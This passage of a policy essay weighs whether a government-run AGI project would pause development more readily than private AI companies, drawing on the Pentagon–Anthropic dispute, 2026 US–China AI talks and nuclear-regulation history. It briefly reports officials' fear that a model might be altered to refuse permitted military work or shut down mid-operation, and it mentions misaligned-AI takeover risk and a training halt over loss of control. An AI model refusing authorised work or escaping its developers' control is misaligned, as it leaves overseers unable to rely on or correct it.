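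Officials might not use a longer lead to slow down. Hadshar and Davidson think that slowing down at the crucial time might become politically harder if the government justified the merger by the need to reach AGI before China. Suppose separate companies have an eight-month lead and the government would use half of it for a four-month pause. If a merger extends the lead to twelve months, but officials who have promised to win will use only a quarter of it, the pause lasts three months.

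The two researchers call their work a rough research note and say it is "very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad". Their best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power in a few hands. They say they could be wrong if China lacked the chips to respond, if regulation could not restrain competition between companies, or if the danger of AI taking over mattered more than they think. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent.

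In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, China might struggle to keep up with a merged American project. But China is less far behind in models than in chips, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. So officials already want to protect the American lead, even without a state project.

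### Replies to Hadshar and Davidson

One commenter on the note thought it had missed the largest effect, which is that centralizing would massively slow progress. If so, a state project could delay dangerous AI without anyone ordering a pause.

The commenters argued about this using two historical examples. The Manhattan Project clearly sped up work on the atomic bomb, but almost nobody in the West had been working on one before. To one commenter, fusion energy looked more like harmful centralization. Many groups were making progress in the 1960s, until supporters of one design, the tokamak, won most of the government funding for about half a century. Another answered that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics, and that governments probably centralized the work because it was hard. The first replied that there may be better designs that nobody could get the money to look for.

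AI today looks more like fusion in the 1960s than the atomic bomb in 1942, since several well-funded groups are already making fast progress. Merging them could therefore slow the work. But much of AI's progress has come from more computing power, and a merged project would have plenty of that. A bureaucratic slowdown would also be a poor substitute for a pause. It would slow safety research too, and it would happen whether or not the models were dangerous. It would also let China catch up, which would make officials less willing to stop later.

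A different argument for merging is that any AGI project might build a catastrophic AI, and one may be enough for disaster, so there should be few projects. If each project has a 5 percent chance of building a catastrophic AI, the chance that at least one of six independent projects does so is about 26 percent. The real difference between six projects and one would be smaller, because companies use similar methods and would tend to make the same mistakes. A single project would also build many models over the years, each with its own risk. Merging therefore reduces the risk only if it leads to fewer models or more care with each.

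The reply most relevant to the choice to stop concerns who would be in charge. One commenter started drafting a similar argument, then decided that the Trump administration would appoint someone who neither understood the dangers nor cared about them. The concern also applies to other administrations. When six companies compete, the least careful one can continue after the other five have stopped, but a single project's decision to stop depends on one appointment. The result could be much better or much worse than what the companies would do, and the project's designers can't know which president will choose its head ten years later.

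### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

No American president has had to decide whether to pause a state AGI project, but the government has had to deal with a company that wanted to limit the government's use of AI.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. The company said AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that mass surveillance would violate fundamental rights.

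In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without those conditions. He also threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, under laws Congress wrote with foreign adversaries in mind. Anthropic's Dario Amodei answered that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger. Duffy's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* quotes a senior defense official who had already told Axios that Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand like this". On February 26 Amodei rejected the Pentagon's final offer and promised to help it move to another supplier.

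The next day, February 27, Trump announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic's tools. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and said no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it. He gave his own department six months to stop using Claude. Within hours, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools.

OpenAI soon announced its own deal with the Pentagon. It said the deal excluded mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Duffy points out that Anthropic had also assumed it could walk away.

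Several agencies said they would stop using Anthropic's tools, and defense contractors began to switch to other suppliers. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business. Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so the company challenged it in two courts, which disagreed.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of Anthropic's supply chain risk designations as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. About a week later, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* in the Milwaukee Sun.

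On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not do work the contract allowed (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the judges also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

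Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it for military work.

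### What the dispute says about a pause

As a customer, the government insisted on deciding how to use the model, and it punished a supplier that wanted a veto. The Cairo Review predicts that if the armed forces come to depend on frontier models, the government will go further and demand guaranteed access and the right to override the company. Officials who worry about a model shutting down during an operation would probably fight a recall of any model they relied on. They would have less reason to fight a pause in development, since existing models would stay in use.

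The dispute is weaker evidence about how officials would respond to signs of danger. The two sides were arguing over how to use an existing model, and nobody had told Hegseth that training the next one might be catastrophic. Personal anger also played a part. If OpenAI did get the limits Anthropic had asked for, the Pentagon objected to Anthropic, or to how it negotiated, at least as much as to the limits.

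One part of the dispute comes closer to testing whether officials would heed a safety warning. Anthropic had warned that its technology was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon still wanted the restriction removed. A warning from the people who built a system should count for a lot, but this one came from a company negotiating a contract, so officials could tell themselves it was a bargaining position. In a state project, the warning would come from the government's own staff, which might make it harder to dismiss, although those staff would also have careers to protect.

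The same administration took security much more seriously in June, when it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 over a jailbreak that the company considered minor. Officials who had objected to a supplier's limits in February were imposing their own. Evidently, they will act on even weak evidence of danger if the decision is theirs. But it also helped that the restriction hurt a company they already disliked, whereas a president who paused a state project would be stopping his own work.

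In June, officials feared what the wrong people might do with the model. That kind of danger can be a reason to build a better model before an enemy does, as it was with the hydrogen bomb. If developers can't control their own model, a more capable one makes the danger worse, and stopping is the obvious response. So the kind of evidence a president sees may matter as much as its strength. The events of 2026 provide only a little evidence about how officials treat a loss of control, because OpenAI, not the government, ordered the halt to its training in September.

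### Investors, voters and generals

A company that pauses alone can lose business to competitors with better models, but a president can't be removed from office that way. The president is also supposed to care about harm to everyone, while a company can lose no more than it is worth, however much harm it causes.

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and continuing to train a model carries a 2 percent chance of a disaster that would destroy the company and cost the public $10 trillion. The company's expected loss from continuing is $20 billion. If a pause would reduce its value by 5 percent, or $50 billion, its investors are better off if it continues. The public's expected loss is $200 billion, so a president who took that loss into account would order the pause, unless he thought that letting China catch up would cost the country even more. That cost is hard to estimate, and it is part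 of military advisers' job to take the risk seriously.

Presidents have overruled those advisers before, as Nixon did on biological weapons. But a president depends on them to learn what a rival is doing, and an adviser who underestimates a rival gets more blame than one who exaggerates the threat. A chief executive also gets warnings about competitors from the sales department, but can test the competitors' models because they are on sale. A president may have only intelligence reports on a secret foreign program.

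Voters would probably push a president toward caution. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These numbers would help a president who wanted to pause, but no one has to act on them. People can think AI is moving too fast and still be angry about a pause that let China get ahead or reduced their retirement savings. They also vote on many other issues. When the industry lost votes over AI in November, voters complained mainly about electricity bills and data centers. Trump can't run for president again, so voters can punish him only through his party. Sixteen days after it lost control of Congress, he was in Shenzhen arguing against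 global rules for AI. The public might have even less influence over a state project run in secret, as the hydrogen bomb program was.

The best direct comparison of executives and presidents comes from September 2026, when AI company heads were, at least in public, more willing to slow AI than the two presidents who could have stopped it, even though the executives' fortunes depended on AI. The heads of four leading AI companies had spoken favorably of slowing down together. Xi visited Washington later that month, and both he and Trump had rebuffed calls from inside the American technology industry to slow down, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

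The executives were offering to give up less than it may seem. A slowdown that applies to everyone sets each company back much less than pausing alone, and an executive who asks for one gets credit for caution whether or not it happens. Their record of pausing alone was mixed, since Anthropic had dropped its promise to do so but OpenAI had stopped training. Trump could have supported a joint slowdown without giving up any program of his own, and he declined. There is little reason to think he would have been more willing if the program had been his.

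Another president might choose differently. Company leaders change too, but their successors face much the same pressure from investors and competitors. A president has more room to follow his or her own judgment, so willingness to stop would vary more from one president to the next than from one company leader to the next.

### Whether a state project would help or hurt a deal with China

If the United States and China both paused, neither would lose ground to the other. A state AGI project could make a joint pause easier to offer, because a president can promise to halt a program that the government directs. To promise that private companies will stop, a president needs a new law or the companies' consent, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably doubt that he will get either. Xi has less of this problem because Beijing can give its companies informal instructions.

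The objection is that China would see a state project as a weapons program and speed up its own. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, warn that modeling an AGI program on the Manhattan Project could start a militarized race that the United States might not win. AI needs data centers and electricity on a huge scale, and China is good at building both. It planned to build 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States.

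Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, would prefer a program like Apollo, which was public and run by civilians. Their program would pay for safety research and for uses such as education and health care, and it would include diplomacy with China. They want the United States to lead in AI and don't propose a pause. But a program that foreigners can watch and that has purposes besides winning would be easier to slow down.

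Apollo is a less comforting model than those who cite it suggest, because it was also a race. In September 1963 President Kennedy proposed to the United Nations that the Americans and Soviets go to the moon together. Congress then barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent. Even a civilian program with a peaceful purpose was hard to share with a rival once politicians had promoted it as a contest.

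China may see little difference between a state project and today's private industry. The Cairo Review argues that if Washington treats frontier AI only as an advantage to deny to China, Beijing will see every link between a laboratory and the government as part of an effort to contain China. Anthropic's models were already helping the armed forces and the National Security Agency while the company was privately owned. A merger would add to Chinese suspicion, which is already high.

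The article proposes instead that the two governments discuss release thresholds and other limits before security officials on each side decide that taking control is the only safe course. It cites OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who has suggested an international body, possibly including China, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs. This idea requires two governments that want limits, but it doesn't require a state project.

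### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after the Washington meeting, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) adds that the two sides would set up a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel does not oblige either side to stop, but it could be useful in a pause, because a government that had just stopped after an accident could tell the other side why.

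In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global regulation of AI and warned that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi instead called for the United States and China to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on some minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

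Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not start major military actions by itself. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. China's official account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records a promise to draw up an "action plan" for a stable relationship.

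Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower but firmer agreement earlier, in November 2024. They agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written summaries.

| Date | What the presidents agreed | Form | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written summaries | None |
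| September 2026 | A dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents | White House announcement | None |
| November 2026 | People take part in major military decisions that use AI | Bessent's account on television | None |
| November 2026 | Some guardrails, without details | Press reports and Trump's remarks | None known |

None of this comes close to a mutual pause, and the lack of a state project does not explain why. Neither president appears to have asked the other to stop. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". It slowed neither side's progress, which may be why it was possible.

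The American and Chinese governments would probably want different kinds of pause. If both countries stopped training on the same day, China would stay behind for as long as the pause lasted. A capability cap at the level of the best American model would suit Beijing better, because Chinese companies could keep training until they reached it, but Washington would be giving up its lead. Beijing would find it harder to accept the first kind, and Washington the second, if the American work were a military program.

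## Outside checks on a government program and on a company

If the people in charge of an AI project don't want to stop, others may be able to make them. Regulators, courts, legislators, journalists, investors, insurers and staff can all put pressure on a project, but how they do so depends on who owns it.

| Who | Pressure on a state program | Pressure on a company |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Mostly persuasion, if both agencies answer to the same president | Fines, lawsuits, refusal of permits |
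| Courts | Cases about procedure, spending and environmental law | Orders to obey the law, and damages |
| Legislators | Budgets, hearings, classified briefings | New laws, hearings, subpoenas |
| Journalists | Leaks, which can be crimes if the material is classified | Leaks, which usually risk a job or a lawsuit |
| Investors and insurers | Almost none | Share prices, loans, the cost of insurance |
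| Staff | Complaints to inspectors or Congress, resignation | Public protest, resignation, a move to a competitor |

### Why one agency has trouble regulating another

The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal argued in *Can the government regulate itself?* (1977) that a government can change a private firm's conduct more easily than another public agency's. One of their reasons, as described in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions* (Koppell, 1998), is that the government can threaten to withhold Medicare payments from a private hospital, but health officials could not do this to the Veterans Administration's hospitals, which Congress funded separately.

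Public agencies also have other goals that can excuse a violation. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power producer with a mission to supply cheap electricity to poor people, had a worse environmental record than most private utilities. A regulator can cancel a company's contract or take it to court, but has no control over another agency's budget, staff or structure. An agency under pressure can also find allies elsewhere in the government. According to Wilson and Rachal, most constitutional scholars thought courts could not settle a dispute between two agencies without violating the separation of powers.

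"When Governments Regulate Governments" concludes that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". Someone who wants strict rules for AGI development might therefore do better to leave it in private hands, contrary to what advocates of a state project hope.

The TVA's Tellico Dam supports their argument but also shows its limits. The dam threatened the snail darter, a small endangered fish. According to the Cato Institute, work continued despite rulings by the interior secretary, and opponents sued in February 1976. The TVA replied that the dam had been more than half built when the Endangered Species Act took effect, and that Congress had funded it every year since 1967. The courts still stopped the dam, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1978. Congress exempted it from the law the next year, and the TVA finished it. Private citizens with a good statute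 could therefore halt a federal project that another department could not, but only until the project's allies changed the statute.

Koppell objects that Wilson and Rachal used only public bodies as examples, so they had no evidence that companies are easier to regulate. He compared 16 published case studies, half of them about public institutions. Courts took an active part in four of the eight public cases but only two of the private ones, which contradicts the idea that public bodies are out of judges' reach. He admits that 16 cases can't settle the question. He also points out that companies can be better at politics than agencies, because they have more money and fewer limits on how they use it.

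In *Public Ownership vs. Energy Conservation* (1985), Wilson and Richardson compared a large public electric utility with a large private one in each of three states. Officials wanted utilities to help customers save electricity and to put off building large power plants. The private utility did more in all three states. Tampa Electric, for example, had 50 people working on conservation, while Jacksonville's city-owned utility had 12.

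The private companies acted out of financial interest, not greater public spirit. State commissions set their prices and had begun refusing to let them recover the full cost of new plants, so building had become a bad investment. The commissions had no comparable power over the city-owned utilities. But two of the three public utilities already had more generating capacity than they needed, so conservation would have done less for them.

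### A test on air and drinking water

Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested the argument on far more cases. They used federal records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals subject to the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities subject to the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Public bodies owned about 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities. Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for differences such as facility size, past violations, and local income and unemployment.

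| What they measured | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Any violation of air rules in a year | About 9 percent more likely |
| A serious ("high-priority") air violation | About 20 percent more likely |
| Health violations at water utilities | About 14 percent more |
| Testing and reporting violations at water utilities | About 29 percent more |
| A sanction after an air violation | No clear difference |
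| A fine after an air violation | About 20 percent less likely |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely, but possibly by chance |

The differences in violations are consistent but small in absolute terms. A public power plant or hospital was about one percentage point more likely than a private one to break the air rules in a given year. Fifty public water utilities would have about one more health violation a year than fifty private ones.

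Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by the different costs that public and private owners face. A private company can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, but a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise the money. A company that breaks the rules can also lose customers and share value, and sometimes loses more this way than from the fine. Konisky and Teodoro point out that no regulator could credibly threaten to put the Navy out of business. Fining a public agency also takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect.

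The results are strongest for facilities that do nearly the same work. When the researchers included every kind of large air polluter, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference could have been due to chance. Konisky cautioned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

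The study's main weakness as evidence about a state AGI project is that federal agencies owned only 137 of the roughly 8,400 facilities. Most of the public owners were cities, counties and other local bodies, which don't answer to the president. The White House doesn't follow a town water utility's paperwork, but a president would surely follow a single program that cost as much as the Manhattan Project. If a regulator found a danger and the president agreed, the program could comply the same day. Lack of money would also be a poor excuse for a program that Congress had funded generously.

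If the president wanted the program to go faster, the regulator would have a harder time restraining it than restraining a city. The Justice Department has long held that one executive agency can't sue another, because both answer to the president. A fine would move money from one federal account to another. Some rules would not apply to the program at all. For example, the Cato Institute says the Federal Trade Commission can fine companies heavily for data breaches, while officials responsible for the federal government's own data losses have often kept their careers.

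A regulator inside the government would restrain a state project little more than the president wanted, unless Congress made the regulator independent and presidents respected its independence. A regulator of private AI companies has stronger powers but, so far, few rules to enforce beyond the states' reporting and audit requirements.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

A government can weaken its regulator by also asking it to promote the technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue making nuclear weapons, encourage private nuclear power, and protect the public from its dangers. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), written by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historians, concludes that one agency could not do all three. The Atomic Energy Commission put weapons and promotion first, and the public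 gradually stopped trusting it on safety.

The conflict appeared as early as 1955, when Willard Libby of the Atomic Energy Commission said he feared that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the benefits of atomic power before they arrived. The next year a group of utilities applied to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, and the Commission granted the permit although its own safety advisers had reservations.

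The Commission damaged its reputation most over emergency cooling. As reactors grew in the 1960s, the advisers realized that a melting core might break through the building designed to contain it. Safety then depended on a backup system that would flood the core with water, but nobody had tested one properly. The Commission diverted money from testing these systems to developing a new type of reactor. When researchers ran small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the break in the system without reaching the core.

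The results did not prove that real cooling systems would fail, because the model core was nine inches long and a real one was twelve feet. But the Commission was seeking President Nixon's support for the new reactor, and utilities wanted faster licensing. The Commission tried to keep the results from the public and withheld them even from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. When they came out, critics demanded a halt to new licenses and the closure of the 11 plants then operating. They got neither, though the Commission's interim safety rules forced some plants to run at lower power.

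A court had more success in slowing the industry. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled on a suit that environmentalists had brought over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. It said the Commission's narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". The Commission's new chairman, James Schlesinger, accepted the ruling, and utilities with nearly finished plants protested that they would face long delays. He told the industry to stop expecting the agency to fight its political battles.

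*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) reports that Congress then split the Commission in a law that President Ford signed on October 11, 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Energy Department, took over research and weapons. Restraint was only part of the motive, since Nixon had asked for a separate licensing agency after the Arab oil embargo, presumably because he wanted nuclear plants approved sooner.

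The split gave privately owned reactors an independent regulator, but the Energy Department continued to set and enforce most of the nuclear safety rules for its own weapons plants, as Wilson and Rachal might have predicted.

Outsiders eventually helped stop work at one of those plants. In June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats in Colorado, which made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, to look for evidence of environmental crimes. The Energy Department suspended plutonium work there later that year and never resumed production. Prosecutors could not charge the department, but they could charge Rockwell, the contractor that ran the plant, and it pleaded guilty in 1992. A state AGI project that relied on contractors would be open to the same kind of pressure. But the Cold War was ending, and the government might have reopened Rocky Flats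 if it had still needed as many weapons.

A state AGI project that judged the safety of its own models would repeat the mistake of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Private ownership doesn't prevent this mistake, since private utilities owned most of the power plants the Commission licensed, and it was lenient because it wanted their industry to succeed. The Commerce Department now similarly promotes exports of American AI while housing the office that tests the companies' models.

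### What secrecy can hide

Outsiders can't object to work they don't know about. Classification can hide a program's existence from the public, and it can let officials continue a program after promising to end it.

The Soviet biological weapons program is the extreme case. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the convention banning such weapons while setting up a larger program to make new ones with genetic engineering. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that the program continued for nearly two decades. Besides five military facilities, it used nearly 50 research institutes and factories that appeared to do civilian work. The convention included no on-site inspections, because the two superpowers had dropped them from a British proposal.

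Few people knew about the Soviet biological weapons program, even within the Soviet government. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the program was more secret than the nuclear weapons program because it was about to become illegal. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a scientist who defected in 1989 revealed that it was ten times as large as American and British intelligence had estimated.

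The Soviets also refused to believe that the Americans had stopped. Nixon's government let foreign reporters watch it dispose of its stocks, and Soviet officials toured the former laboratories in August 1972. The KGB still told Soviet weapons scientists that the American work was continuing. Zilinskas thinks the general in charge of the Soviet program probably told his colleagues that the American work had moved to private companies and universities. This was false, but a similar suspicion would be natural with AI. If the United States closed a state AGI project, China would want to know what Google and Microsoft were doing with their data centers.

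Independent courts, a free press and an elected opposition would make it much harder for an American president to run a program like the Soviet one. Large AI training also needs buildings and power lines that satellites can see. But nobody can tell from satellite images whether a data center is training a new model or running an old one, and American officials can hide small violations of a presidential order, as the CIA did when it secretly kept shellfish toxin for five years.

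Classification can also defeat a lawsuit. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy did not have to publish an environmental study of a site in Hawaii that could store nuclear weapons, because the Navy could neither confirm nor deny that it kept weapons there. The environmental law still applied, but no judge could check whether the Navy had obeyed it. A lawsuit against a secret data center might fail for the same reason.

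One reply to concerns about government secrecy is that companies keep secrets too, including about their strongest models. Members of Congress have no right to inspect a company's laboratory without a law or a subpoena. Congress could open a state program to a committee with security clearances, its own auditors and on-site inspectors.

That would be an advantage, but the history of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy shows that it can achieve little. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", but the Commission still hid the cooling tests from it. The committee also rarely used what it knew to slow nuclear development. It had pushed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and in 1956 two of its members proposed a bill for the government to build six reactors because private companies were moving too slowly. The bill narrowly failed. Legislators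 often join such a committee because they value the technology, and they can't easily ask the public for help when their evidence is classified.

Congress could also require access to private laboratories, as Dario Amodei has proposed for independent evaluators, so outsiders could inspect a company as well as a state project. A company's secrets are also less protected from leaks. An employee who tells a reporter about a dangerous model may lose a job or face a lawsuit, while an official who reveals a classified one may go to prison. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's and Anthropic's troubles in 2026 came from people who talked to reporters, and far fewer of them would have talked if the models had been classified.

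### Lawsuits, insurers and share prices

People harmed by a company can sue it for damages, but the federal government is immune from many such claims. In the 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada drifted over towns in Utah and neighboring states. Residents with cancer sued the government, and similar claims could have bankrupted a company. In 1984 a judge found the government negligent in several cases, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 1987 because the law bars suits over officials' policy decisions, even careless ones.

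Lawsuits have already changed what AI companies sell. In November 2025, Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with the bots after several families sued the company over harm to their children. The change restricted one product but did not affect the training of new models. Other suits, like the subscribers' antitrust case, work against restraint.

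Private insurers nearly prevented the nuclear power industry in the 1950s. They would cover a plant for only $60 million, far less than a serious accident might cost, and manufacturers warned that they could not go ahead without more protection. In 1957 Congress promised another $500 million of public money per accident and capped liability at the total. The insurers' caution was useful information about the danger, but the government overrode it because it wanted the reactors. The government could do the same for AI companies, and a state AGI project would not need an insurer at all.

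Investors can stop a company by refusing to fund it further. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless taxis of Cruise, owned by General Motors, after one dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. The regulator and the owner had together ended a dangerous AI project within 14 months, but Cruise's competitor Waymo kept expanding.

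Investors in frontier AI have shown little sign of acting this way over safety. The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 mostly reflected doubts about profits, and a company might respond to such doubts by releasing models sooner to bring in revenue. Share prices would probably make a company more cautious only if an accident was bad enough to threaten the company and if investors could see who was to blame.

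### Staff who speak up or leave

Employees have pressed for restraint in both government programs and companies. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at the government's Livermore weapons laboratory, argued publicly that the radiation the Atomic Energy Commission allowed from nuclear plants could cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone received that dose. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Most experts thought these estimates were far too high because hardly anyone would receive that much radiation. The Commission still proposed in 1971 to cut permitted releases about a hundredfold, partly to reassure the public. Gofman and Tamplin could publish their argument because their work was unclassified, and people took it seriously because they worked at a government laboratory.

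In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Several resigned, and Google let the contract expire. The Pentagon gave the work to other companies.

Staff can use the same power against restraint. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had a duty to put the company's mission ahead of profit, fired Sam Altman for not being candid with it. The board did not cite a safety problem. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. Many of them held shares that investors were about to buy at a high price. Altman was back within five days. A board that tried to halt training for a year might face a similar revolt.

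If the government took over frontier AI work and banned private companies from doing it, researchers who disliked a pause could not threaten to leave for an American competitor. Those who thought the work too dangerous could still quit, without worrying that their best alternative was building the same thing for someone else.
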